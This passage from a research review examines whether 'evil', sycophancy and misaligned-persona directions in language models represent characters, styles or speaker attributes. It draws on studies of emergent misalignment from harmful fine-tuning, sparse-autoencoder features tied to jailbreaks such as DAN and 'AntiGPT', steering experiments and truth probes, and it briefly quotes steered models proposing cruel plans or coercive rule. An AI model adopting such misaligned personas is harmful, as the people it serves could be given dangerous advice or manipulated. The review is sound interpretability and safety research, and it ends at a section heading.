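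The stages of post-training affected the traits differently. Training on example conversations weakened steering only for impoliteness. Steering for evil and sycophancy weakened at the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. If the evil direction mainly controlled rudeness, the polite example conversations should have weakened it too. However, in a two-dimensional map of all the vectors, evil and impoliteness moved along parallel paths during pre-training, which the researchers think may mean that their representations are intertwined.

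The result for evil was weaker in a second open model, Apertus-8B. Its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pre-training, already had usable trait directions. But evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of about 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model. Early directions for evil, the trait most relevant to emergent misalignment, therefore remained effective in only one of the two models.

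It is also unclear how much the early vectors have in common with the final direction. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, steering with an early vector moves an activation only 30% as far along the final direction as steering with a final vector of the same length. That movement may be enough to produce the trait, or the early vector may produce it in some other way.

### Evil in descriptions, dialogue and stories

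Ordinary text conveys character in several forms, so the researchers extracted the evil direction from OLMo-3 in two more ways. In one, the model wrote Alex's next line in a short conversation. In the other, it continued a story after reading example stories with an evil or a good character.

The directions from descriptions, dialogue and stories all had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another. The judge model was not responsible for these differences, since replacing it gave almost the same direction for each form, with similarities of 0.93 to 0.99. Suppose each direction, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a shared part s and a part u of its own, with all these parts perpendicular:

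v₁ = s + u₁ and v₂ = s + u₂, so v₁ · v₂ = ‖s‖²

A cosine similarity below 0.5 then means that the shared part accounts for less than half of each direction's squared length.

Even so, each direction worked on the other forms. The model's average evil score without steering was 1.6 out of 100, and steering raised it by 9.9 to 12.8 points, depending on where the direction came from. The direction from stories had a larger effect on dialogue than the direction from dialogue did, 25.5 points compared with 18.8. The directions are therefore unlikely to control only the conventions of one kind of writing.

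The kind of evil also varied with the direction used for steering. Harm as a means to an end was the most common kind with every direction, but the direction from descriptions produced more attacks on people who had challenged Alex, while the direction from dialogue produced more harm justified by moral ideals and very little sadism. Evil in this model therefore seems to be a group of related directions, and the extraction prompts influence which of them researchers find.

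### Persona features in open models

OpenAI's search for persona features used a private model, but other researchers have found similar features in models anyone can download. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. They measured how this changed the activations just before the model's answer, then looked for the sparse-autoencoder features whose directions best matched the change. From the top 200 in each model, they chose ten that seemed relevant to misalignment.

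Several of these features fit the character view. One in Llama is most active on versions of the DAN jailbreak that tell the model to be evil. One in Qwen is active on fictional villains such as Sauron. Steering with another Qwen feature, which is active on descriptions of torture, made the model write that it took pleasure in people's suffering.

Other features have less to do with characters. One Llama feature activates both on the "AntiGPT" jailbreak, which tells the model to do the opposite of what it normally would, and on ordinary text about opposites and antonyms. A model could have learned this feature from a thesaurus, and applying "opposite" to a helpful assistant would give a harmful one. Another Llama feature activates on requests for nonsense. When the researchers steered the model with it and asked how to make a quick buck, the model suggested folding a paper clip 17 times to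 create a temporal rift.

Removing the ten features at a single layer substantially reduced misaligned answers in both models but did not eliminate them. The choice of features also doesn't depend much on chance, since 145 of the top 200 features in Llama and 158 in Qwen were the same in all three repeated fine-tuning runs.

However, many of the features also became more active after training on good medical advice, though by a smaller amount. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat models strongly suppress these features and that any fine-tuning slightly reduces the suppression. A rise in a persona feature's activity therefore does not by itself show that the training data depicted a bad character.

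In a comparison they describe as preliminary, Arditi and Chen also found that an autoencoder trained only on pre-training text yielded substantially fewer features relevant to misalignment than those trained on chats. This is a little surprising if the features come from characters in books and web pages. But OpenAI's autoencoder was also trained only on pre-training text, and it did yield the toxic persona feature. It was about 16 times larger than Arditi and Chen's and trained on 200 times more tokens. A small autoencoder may not have room for features that are rare in ordinary text.

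### Searching a million web documents

Vetter and colleagues used the same autoencoders for Llama and Qwen, and added Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and compared it with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject. This comparison filters out features that rise equally after both kinds of training. They then chose 126 candidate features across the four models and steered with each.

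Twenty-five of these features produced misalignment in models that had not received the harmful training. The largest effect came from a Gemma 3 feature that is active on attempts to make an assistant "uncensored" or "evil". Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned while no more than 10% were incoherent. Harmful fine-tuning of the same model never made more than 35% of answers misaligned. The steered model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, but it sometimes added that they were hypothetical, which makes it look as if the model was acting a part.

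Most features had much weaker effects. The strongest feature in each of the other three models produced misalignment rates of 16% to 35%, and those models' candidates averaged between 2% and 5%. Random features from the same top-200 lists averaged 0.2% or less.

To find out what kind of text these features respond to, the researchers took a million web documents, split equally among 24 topics, from a public collection used to train language models. They measured the average activity of each of 23 features on every document, then examined the 1,000 documents that activated each feature most. Many of these documents described fictional villains, often on fan websites, or people who dominated and coerced others. The Gemma 3 feature with the 62% effect had the clearest connection to villains.

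The documents for the features related to sarcasm, by contrast, covered many subjects and genres, and in some cases no topic made up more than 10% of the total. They had in common only a mocking, ironic or cynical way of writing. A feature that controls style would be active on the same documents.

Even the documents about domination don't always have a bad person as the speaker. Some are first-person accounts of abuse, which victims are more likely to write than abusers. One of the Llama features Arditi and Chen found is active on discussions of abusive relationships, including educational discussions. When they steered with it, the model wrote that as ruler of the world it would isolate anyone who disobeyed. So a feature for the topic of coercion can make the Assistant sound like a coercive character.

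The search cannot show that these documents taught the models anything. The developers have not published the models' training data, so the search used this collection instead. A feature also responds to any text that fits it, even text the model has never seen, so a villain story written after training could activate the Gemma 3 feature as strongly as one from the training data.

### Training on the documents

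Vetter and colleagues therefore tested whether the documents could cause misalignment. For one feature in each of three models, they selected 1,000 of the most relevant documents and had a language model write a matching user request for each. Another model removed web clutter from the documents but kept their content and tone. They then fine-tuned the three models to answer each request with its document.

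Human-written text alone did not reliably produce emergent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, where 32% of the answers were also incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini use each document only as inspiration for a new request and reply, and this worked better. The table compares the percentages of misaligned answers after training on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate:

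| Training examples | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents found with the feature | 2.29% | 4.58% |
| Synthetic replies based on those documents | 6.25% | 10.42% |
| Synthetic replies based on random documents | 3.75% | 3.96% |

The documents' topics matter, since synthetic replies based on random documents had less effect. Synthetic replies also worked across models. At a lower learning rate, Gemma 2 reached 10.83% after training on replies based on the documents found using Gemma 3's feature.

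Incoherence makes the results for human-written text harder to interpret, because only coherent answers can count as misaligned. After training on the human-written documents, 73% of Gemma 2's answers were incoherent. Among the coherent answers, about 8.6% were misaligned, compared with 7.5% after synthetic replies. For Gemma 3, the figures are 6.7% and 11.5%. The human-written documents may therefore have had more effect than the table suggests, but random human-written documents gave similarly low misalignment and high incoherence, so the effect probably has little to do with villains.

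The weak effect of villain stories fits the character view. A helpful assistant could reply with such a document if the user's request called for it, just as an honest programmer could write insecure code for a lesson, so the example reveals nothing bad about the Assistant. A synthetic reply is more likely to express the harmful attitude as the Assistant's own. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may connect a persona from pre-training to the assistant role, with synthetic data as an "efficient pointer".

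Another, more ordinary explanation for the results is that synthetic replies look like the conversations these models normally have, so the models can learn from them without losing the ability to answer questions. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of phrasing typical of language models. Training models on human-written replies that answer ordinary questions with the same harmful attitudes would help distinguish the two.

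### What fine-tuning reuses

Work on individual neurons also suggests that fine-tuning reuses what a model already has. A neuron in an MLP adds the same vector to the residual stream every time it is active, multiplied by its current activation:

contribution = a × w

Here a is the activation and w is the neuron's fixed output vector. Researchers had largely moved away from studying individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute rather than what they respond to. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

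In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The models included some with emergent misalignment and some with backdoors, which are behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training.

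A reused function can be much smaller than a character. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. If fine-tuning strengthened a few hundred neurons that each contributed a word or idea related to cruelty, it would reuse functions learned in pre-training, but not necessarily a representation of a cruel person.

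Fine-tuning also reuses directions for habits that have nothing to do with character. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* examines backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. A direction already present in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B causes backtracking when researchers add it to a version trained to reason. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue more generally that a base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning usually works this way, its reuse of a direction for malice is weak evidence that the direction represents a character.

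### Why origin does not choose between the views

The argument from origin doesn't show that these directions represent characters. Even if models learn them from text about characters, a model could learn every alternative from the same text. Villain stories contain people who want to hurt others, sinister dialogue, threats and scenes of violence. To predict these stories, a model would need to handle all of these, and a direction for any one of them would appear early in pre-training and be most active on villain stories.

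The accumulation account is also compatible with this origin. Cruelty and bad advice could come to share weights because they occur together in pre-training text, even if the model attributes neither to a person.

Early formation counts against the idea that post-training creates the evil direction, for instance as the reverse of the Assistant it is meant to build. Lu and colleagues' finding that the Assistant Axis also has effects in base models is further evidence against this idea. But the evidence does little to distinguish between a character, a speaker attribute and a style control, because all three could form in pre-training.

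### What an attribution study would need

Suppose researchers measured a feature's average activity on four kinds of passage and got these invented numbers:

| | Villainous style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Bad character | 10 | 8 |
| Good character | 3 | 1 |

Changing the character from good to bad adds 7 to the feature's activation, whichever style the passage uses, and changing the style from plain to sinister adds 2, so this feature mainly tracks character. If character added 2 and style added 7, it would mainly track style. But researchers who compared only sinister-sounding villains with plain-spoken heroes would find a difference of 9 in both cases. Web text contains many more of these two combinations than of the others, so researchers cannot tell the two kinds of feature apart by looking at the documents that activate them most.

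A controlled study would therefore need passages that combine character and style in less common ways. An aunt who really wants her nephew to enjoy his drink could speak with the same silky politeness as the poisoning countess, and a murderer could discuss his plans in plain language. The researchers would also need to control for subject, for example with a report on accidental poisoning that contains death and danger but no malicious person.

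These passages would show what a feature responds to after training. To find out where it came from, researchers would have to train new models on altered data. One model could be trained on stories with the villains removed but the style kept, and another on plain prose about the same villains. A third could be trained with an equal amount of unrelated text removed, in case any reduction in data weakens the direction. If the malice direction came from characters, it should be weakest in the model trained without villains.

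Experiments that change training data are possible on a smaller scale. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) summarises one in which discussion of AI in the pre-training data increased misalignment. Adding synthetic documents about well-aligned AI later in training reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Such experiments give better evidence of cause than a search for documents that activate a direction. But they also can't separate the effects of style and conduct unless the added documents change how the AI characters behave while keeping their style constant.

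Researchers could also use a model whose training text lacks a whole class of documents. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, which includes many villains but no chatbots or jailbreaks. If researchers found a direction for malice in this model, and it responded to similar inputs and had similar steering effects to the directions in modern models, they could rule out jailbreak prompts as a necessary source.

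Researchers might be able to compare several versions of the training data without completing pre-training each time, because OLMo-3's evil direction reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens. But the direction changed considerably after that point, and a model that early in training may be too limited to show emergent misalignment. Short runs could test whether a malice direction needs stories about villains to form, but testing whether those stories make bad advice spread from one subject to another would take longer runs.

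## Whether beliefs and other traits come along

Someone who deliberately gives dangerous advice knows it is dangerous and usually has a motive. If fine-tuning on bad advice brings out a character like this, the model's harmful answers should come with matching beliefs, preferences and a self-description. A style control or a single speaker attribute could produce harmful answers without them. Checking whether these traits appear together is therefore a better test of the character view than checking how long a direction has existed.

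Reasons to doubt that misaligned models are this coherent include their varied misalignment profiles and the instability that some researchers call persona-model collapse. More direct tests examine models' self-descriptions, the statements they treat as true, their preferences, and whether a trait stays the same when the role changes.

### How misaligned models describe themselves

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether harmful models also describe themselves as harmful. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of bad data: insecure code, and bad advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security. Each copy answered 350 questions on stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. A judge model rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted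 as harmful.

The researchers then showed each copy two descriptions of AI systems and asked which one it resembled more closely in its values and behaviour. One might describe a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes, and the other an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary. They used 150 such items and repeated each one ten times.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the harmful description |
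|---|---|---|
| Finance, medicine and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models trained on finance, medicine and sports fit the character view well, because their self-descriptions changed along with their conduct. The other three, trained on code, security and law, gave harmful answers while consistently identifying with the harmless system. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split. It chose the harmful description 95%, 81% and 76% of the time after training on finance, sports and medicine, and the harmless one 99%, 90% and 86% of the time after training on code, security and law. Legal advice falls on the same side as code, so the split is not simply between code and advice, and Weckauff and colleagues do not know which property of the data is responsible.

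A supporter of the character view could say that all six models have the same malicious character and that three of them lie about it. This is possible, but then the view would have fitted either result. The three models that chose the harmless description also don't seem to be lying carefully, since they rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), while the original model rated itself 0.04.

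Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some training data strengthens the traits behind harmful behaviour but has little effect on those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular. This was true of every model, including those whose conduct and self-description matched, so it can't explain why only some of them matched. It also doesn't rule out an agent, because how a person behaves and how they see themselves are different properties, and a model could represent both as belonging to the same speaker.

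In another task, each model saw one of its own answers beside an alternative and chose the one it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time, but its own harmless answers at a rate near or below chance. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its own harmful ones 14% of the time. Because these rates depended so heavily on whether the answer was harmful, the task may not test whether the models know their own behaviour.

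However, whenever the model's own answer was harmful, the alternative was safe, and vice versa. A model could produce the first pattern by always picking the more harmful answer, or the second by always picking the safer one, without recognising its own answers. The insecure-code model chose the safe answer 97% of the time when that answer was its own and 86% of the time when it was not. The task therefore mainly shows that each model's self-description stays the same when the question changes.

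The models were also poor at predicting how a judge would score their answers. All six overestimated the harm in their harmless answers and underestimated it in their harmful ones, even when they could see the answer. The models with matching self-descriptions did no better than the others. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious assistant can call itself malicious without any access to its internal states, because such a character would say so.

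In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) examines a year of experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything. He concludes that the results are "fairly messy" and that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. It is therefore safer to treat a model's self-description as part of its behaviour than as a report on what causes that behaviour.

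The self-description can also change without a similar change in behavior. Weckauff and colleagues trained a model on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on bad advice. It rated itself as more misaligned than a model trained only on the bad advice, but it gave harmful answers about equally often.

### Changing a self-description with one vector

A model that learns to choose risky gambles will often describe itself as a risk-taker, even if none of its training examples contain a self-description. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, studied how much has to change inside a model for this to happen.

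The researchers trained one model to take gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it wins by getting someone to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". They then asked the models about their behaviour, such as whether the coding model wrote secure or insecure code.

To reduce the effect of fine-tuning to one vector, they recorded how it changed the model's activations at the last 20 tokens of a prompt and took the first principal component of those changes. They added this vector to the original model, whose weights they had not altered. They also made a second vector by adjusting its numbers until the answers in the training data became as probable as possible. The table shows how often each model described the trained behaviour correctly:

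| Behaviour | Fine-tuned model | Original model with main direction of change | Original model with optimised vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky gambles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 56% | 53% | 61% |

A single vector was enough to reproduce nearly all of the change in self-description. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) could explain this, since it found that LoRA fine-tuning can have much the same effect as adding a constant vector to the activations. The researchers extracted such vectors from fine-tuned models and used them alone. In early layers, the vectors worked about as well as the fine-tuning, though less reliably.

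Bozoukov and colleagues found little overlap between vectors for recklessness with money and with code, though one might expect a vector that brought out a reckless character to affect both. They trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on gambles and one on insecure code, and the resulting vectors had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. When they used the gambling vectors to steer answers about code, only 18% to 22% of the answers described insecure coding. The code vectors had even less effect on answers about gambling, at 10% to 11%.

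Projecting the code vectors out of the gambling vectors left 92% to 100% of the self-descriptions intact. This result adds little evidence, because at a cosine similarity of −0.27 the projection removes only about 7% of a vector's squared length. But the poor transfer suggests that these models learn separate facts about themselves, such as "I take risks with money" and "I write insecure code", without connecting them through a common character.

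This may also explain an apparent conflict with Weckauff and colleagues, whose insecure-code model always identified with the harmless AI. Bozoukov and colleagues asked their model about its code, while Weckauff and colleagues asked theirs about its values. A model could describe its code accurately and still call its values good. However, the two studies used different versions of Qwen, so no model has shown both results.

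Kocielnik and colleagues separated self-description from conduct more directly. Some of their directions changed a model's questionnaire answers but not its play in two gambling games. They built others from the model's own choices, by contrasting game positions where it was inclined to go further with positions where it was inclined to stop. These directions changed play in all 16 combinations of direction, model and game, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. They were also specific to one game, keeping about 7% of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other game.

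The researchers then added a choice direction and a self-description direction together. When both pointed towards risk or both away from it, play and questionnaire answers moved the same way in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-description direction, play and answers moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could describe itself as more cautious while gambling more. If one represented risk-taker produced both the answers and the play, they should have been harder to separate. Separating them met some resistance in Llama and Ministral but none in Qwen.

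These results do not entirely fit those of Bozoukov and colleagues, who optimised a vector on training data about choices and found that it also changed the model's self-description. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen a link between choices and self-description that is weak in the original model. But the optimised vector worked in a model whose weights had not been changed, so at least that model must already have had some such link.

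### Beliefs during role-play

Beliefs are a harder test for the character view than self-descriptions, because a model can learn a phrase such as "I am evil" without much else changing. Researchers often look for beliefs with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations for statements known to be true or false. The probe learns a direction along which the true and false statements differ, and can then score new statements.

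Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked four models (a Qwen, a Llama, a Gemma and an OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, then gave them falsehoods that people believed at the time. In this role, the models called 41% to 89% of the falsehoods true, compared with 3% to 6% normally. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true".

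So far this looks like a character with beliefs, since both the answers and the activations changed to suit the scholar. Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations and repeated the questions. If the answers depended on those directions, the effect of the role should have largely disappeared. The share of the effect that depends on them is

share = 1 − (effect with the directions removed) / (original effect)

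and it was between 0% and 13%. Suppose a model accepts 5% of the falsehoods normally and 65% in the role, which is an effect of 60 percentage points. Even a share of 13% would leave an effect of about 52 points, so the model would still accept 57% of the falsehoods.

Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. He got similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when they learned the role through fine-tuning.

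A reading can predict an answer this well without causing it. A barometer predicts storms, but holding its needle still does not prevent them, because falling air pressure affects the needle and the weather separately. The instruction to play a scholar could likewise change the truth reading and the answer separately.

A represented agent is a structure that the model uses to work out what the speaker does. In the story of the poisoned wine, the countess urges her nephew to drink because she believes he suspects nothing. If a researcher erased that belief from the activations and she still urged him in the same words, the model must have computed her words from something else. Her belief would be readable from the activations but would play no part in producing her behaviour. A model could come to encode such a belief just by processing text about poisoners, so finding it is weak evidence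 that the model represents her as an agent.

Ghosh's result also does not show that the scholar lacks beliefs. He is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and he tested only linear probes. The model might store the relevant information nonlinearly, or in several places, so that removing one copy makes little difference.

A general truth direction may also be the wrong place to look for a character's beliefs. To write a convincing scholar of 1500, a model has to track what he would believe while retaining the information that he is wrong. It needs to represent something like "he thinks the Sun circles the Earth", which is different from representing the statement as true. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements has no examples of this distinction to learn from.

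### How far a role changes what a model treats as true

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used behavioural tests as well as probes. For each of 15 historical roles, including Darwin and Aristotle, they wrote false statements the person would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on similar topics the person would have rejected.

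They put a statement from the person's era into the model's mouth and then challenged it: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the statement, to see whether the model would reason from it. They rescaled the probe so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

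| Training | Rise in truth reading | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad data causing emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 in-character answers gave the person's name, birthplace and occupation correctly 98% of the time, but it usually abandoned the person's beliefs when challenged. A model can therefore take on a person's identity without the person's beliefs. Character training had a deeper effect. It used a written account of the person's voice and worldview, taught the model to prefer answers in character, and ended with self-descriptions written as the person.

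The emergent misalignment results favour the character view most, because they suggest that harmful fine-tuning changes more than an act. The probe readings rose most for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators. The model also defended its false claims and reasoned from them. These tests measure behaviour directly, so they would still be evidence even if what the probe measures had no effect on the answers.

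But the rows of the table do not test the same statements. The roles involve old science and other beliefs of the period, while the misaligned model faced claims from 13 categories, including some neutral controls, and defended 218 of 390. A model that defends false claims on many subjects might have stopped conceding to users without adopting a villain's beliefs. Only 6% of this Llama model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, so whatever changed its truth readings rarely showed in ordinary conversation.

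Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief, but their readings for the roles agree with Ghosh's in one respect. When the model was prompted to play a historical person, the probes gave more favourable readings to falsehoods the person would have accepted than to ones they would have rejected, and this held for all 15 roles. The readings follow the character even when the model gives up the belief under mild pressure.

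### Preferences that follow the character

Preferences have given the character view better support than beliefs. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which one each model chose to do. From these choices they calculated a score for every task, with higher scores for tasks the model chose more often. They then trained a probe to predict the score from the model's activations:

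predicted score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation at the end of the task prompt, b is a constant, and w is what they call the preference vector.

The researchers trained the probe on the default Assistant, which generally prefers harmless tasks to harmful ones. They then told Gemma to play an evil character and used the probe to score 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. On average, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than their harmless pairs for the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher for the evil character. A separate model that only encodes the meaning of text gave harmful tasks lower scores in both cases, so the words of the prompt do not easily explain the reversal.

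The preference vector also affects which task the model chooses. When the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% at one extreme of steering to 99% at the other. The same vector raised the average probability for six other characters from about 5% to 95%. Steering with a random vector of the same size had no effect.

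*Where is the Mind?* cites this study to argue that a persona does more than filter how a model expresses its own judgments. It gives a truth direction that depends on the role as another example, and suggests that the judgments themselves may belong to the current persona. Ghosh's experiments show why the truth direction is the weaker example, since only the preference vector has a demonstrated effect on choices that matches its readings.

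In open-ended conversations, steering with the preference vector made the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian, but it did not make the Assistant measurably more evil. A style control with one fixed effect would not produce these differences. The vector seems to represent something like "the current speaker would like this", and the rest of the model determines who the speaker is.

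One would expect a represented agent to have such a vector, but the vector alone is not an agent. It contains no information about why the evil character prefers harmful tasks, and it captures only some of the character's preferences. The correlation between the Assistant's probe and the evil character's scores was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance. This is still informative because the two characters' preferences had a correlation of −0.15, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have produced a negative correlation.

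### The same trait in different roles

If a trait direction represents a property that any speaker can have, it should be much the same whoever is speaking. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tested this by extracting trait directions again while the model played different roles. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended on the role, and the differences were consistent across traits and roles. They also corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and how well the directions worked for monitoring.

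One reading is that traits belong to characters. A judge might show assertiveness by interrupting a lawyer, and a street preacher by shouting at a crowd, so a model that represented them as people might represent their assertiveness differently. The other reading is that trait directions are sensitive to any kind of context, including role.

The extraction method could produce different directions even if the model represented the trait in exactly the same way. Suppose the first number in a toy residual stream measures assertiveness and the third registers that a speaker is acting out of character. For the Assistant, the average might be (2, 1, 0) over assertive responses and (0, 1, 0) over meek ones. A drill sergeant is more assertive to begin with, and a meek one is out of character, so his averages might be (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2). Subtracting gives

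- Assistant: (2, 0, 0)
- drill sergeant: (2, 0, −2)

The cosine similarity between these directions is only 0.71, although assertiveness differs by 2 in both cases. The sergeant's direction also reflects how unusual it is for a sergeant to be meek.

Earlier results favour the context reading. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the direction for evil differed between descriptions, dialogue and stories, and Yoo and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis differed between languages. Neither group set out to change who the character was. To show that traits belong to characters, researchers would need to find that changing the character alters a direction more than changing the setting, language or format does.

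Some traits persist when the model changes character. Danilov and colleagues checked whether the features that produce the Assistant's habits in Gemma-3-4B stayed active when the model played four other roles, one of which was a dog. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each of the other roles. Another, which introduces the model's identity as an AI, was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the role.

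A dog has no obvious reason to validate anyone's emotions, so this habit seems to belong more to the model, or to the situation of replying to a user, than to any of the characters. These features were typically more active for the Assistant itself, and a weakly active feature may not affect the text, so their presence in other characters may not show that the Assistant is an actor playing those parts. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences common to all their characters, which an actor behind the roles might have, and found no clear sign of any.

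### Combining two traits

The traits of one person have to be compatible, so it is worth knowing what happens when researchers steer towards two traits at once. Zeng and colleagues did this in Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, such as optimism, sarcasm and evil, adding both directions at full strength in the same layer. They compared each trait's score with the highest score it had reached alone:

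- In 64 pairs, both traits remained strong.
- In 67 pairs, one trait remained strong and the other fell by more than 20 points out of 100.
- In 40 pairs, both traits fell by more than 20 points.

If both directions described one speaker, the result should depend partly on whether a person could easily have both traits. Zeng and colleagues instead found that it mainly varied with how strongly the model showed the traits without steering. Both traits fell in 40 pairs, and in all of them the model showed little of either trait without steering. This never happened in the 51 pairs that included a trait the model already showed strongly.

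A default trait may survive simply because it does not depend on steering. The 40 failures could also come from the combined strength of two vectors, since two perpendicular vectors of equal length move an activation about 1.4 times as far as one. A comparison with random vectors would have helped to distinguish this kind of damage from a clash between traits, but the study did not include one.

Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows that a trait can appear without the aims that should go with it. When they added the evil direction from the fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b to the original model, the average evil score reached 62 out of 100 at the most effective layer. Some answers were still refusals. These began in the model's written reasoning, where it identified the content as harmful and went back to following its safety policies, which a thoroughly malicious character would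 have no reason to do.

The spread of the scores fits the character view better. Their standard deviation was 44, close to the maximum of about 49 for an average of 62, so most answers must have scored either very high or very low. This could mean that the steered model switched between a malicious speaker and the usual Assistant instead of becoming moderately malicious throughout, though some judge models tend to give extreme scores anyway.

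### Whether a role's name predicts its effect

Role vectors are another way to check which traits come with a role, because the role's name suggests some of them. A sceptic should be less likely to agree with a user, and a peacekeeper more likely. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues tested this in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), using role vectors that Lu and colleagues had made for other purposes. They first subtracted the model's default activation from each vector.

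They used 300 philosophical questions on which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. The measure of sycophancy was

s = log P(answer that matches the user's opinion) − log P(other answer)

They chose the steering strength for each vector using a separate set of questions. For comparison, they built a vector specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 labelled pairs of answers.

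Vectors for three critical roles (sceptic, devil's advocate and judge) reduced sycophancy, on average, 68% as much as the purpose-built vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. They were nearly orthogonal to that vector, with every cosine similarity below 0.17 in absolute value. A vector for a type of person therefore affected a trait that nobody had used to construct the vector, as the character view predicts.

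The 98% result for Qwen is weaker than it appears, because random vectors of the same size also reduced its sycophancy. The effects of the critical roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect, and the effects of the critical roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average.

Part of the change may also be in phrasing. In one example, Gemma under the sceptic vector told a user "I must respectfully disagree", where the unsteered model had flattered him, but it chose the same one of the two answers as before. The vectors did not make the model disagree with everything, however. In a small test, Qwen answered correctly on all 16 factual claims when steered towards the sceptic or the judge, as it did without steering.

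Steering Gemma towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator changed its sycophancy only slightly and inconsistently, even though these roles sound agreeable. Gemma had agreed with the user on about 60% of the questions before steering, so there was room for an increase. Qwen had started at 84%, which left less room, and its pacifist vector made the text collapse into repetition.

The default Assistant may already be as agreeable as a peacekeeper. Each role vector measures the difference between a role and the Assistant, so the peacekeeper's vector would contain little extra agreement. Role vectors could then still carry a character's traits, but a role's effect would depend on the model's starting behavior.

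Two other critical roles, scientist and contrarian, are harder to explain in this way. Both could reduce sycophancy in both models, but the researchers had to steer towards these roles in Gemma and away from them in Qwen. If the contrarian vector captures what "contrarian" means to a reader, steering towards it in one model should not have the same effect as steering away from it in the other.

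## Tests that would separate the views

Neither a direction's name nor a trait score is enough to show what the direction represents, so researchers need experiments in which the views predict different results. Five designs look useful, and researchers have already run parts of each.

### Choices without tone

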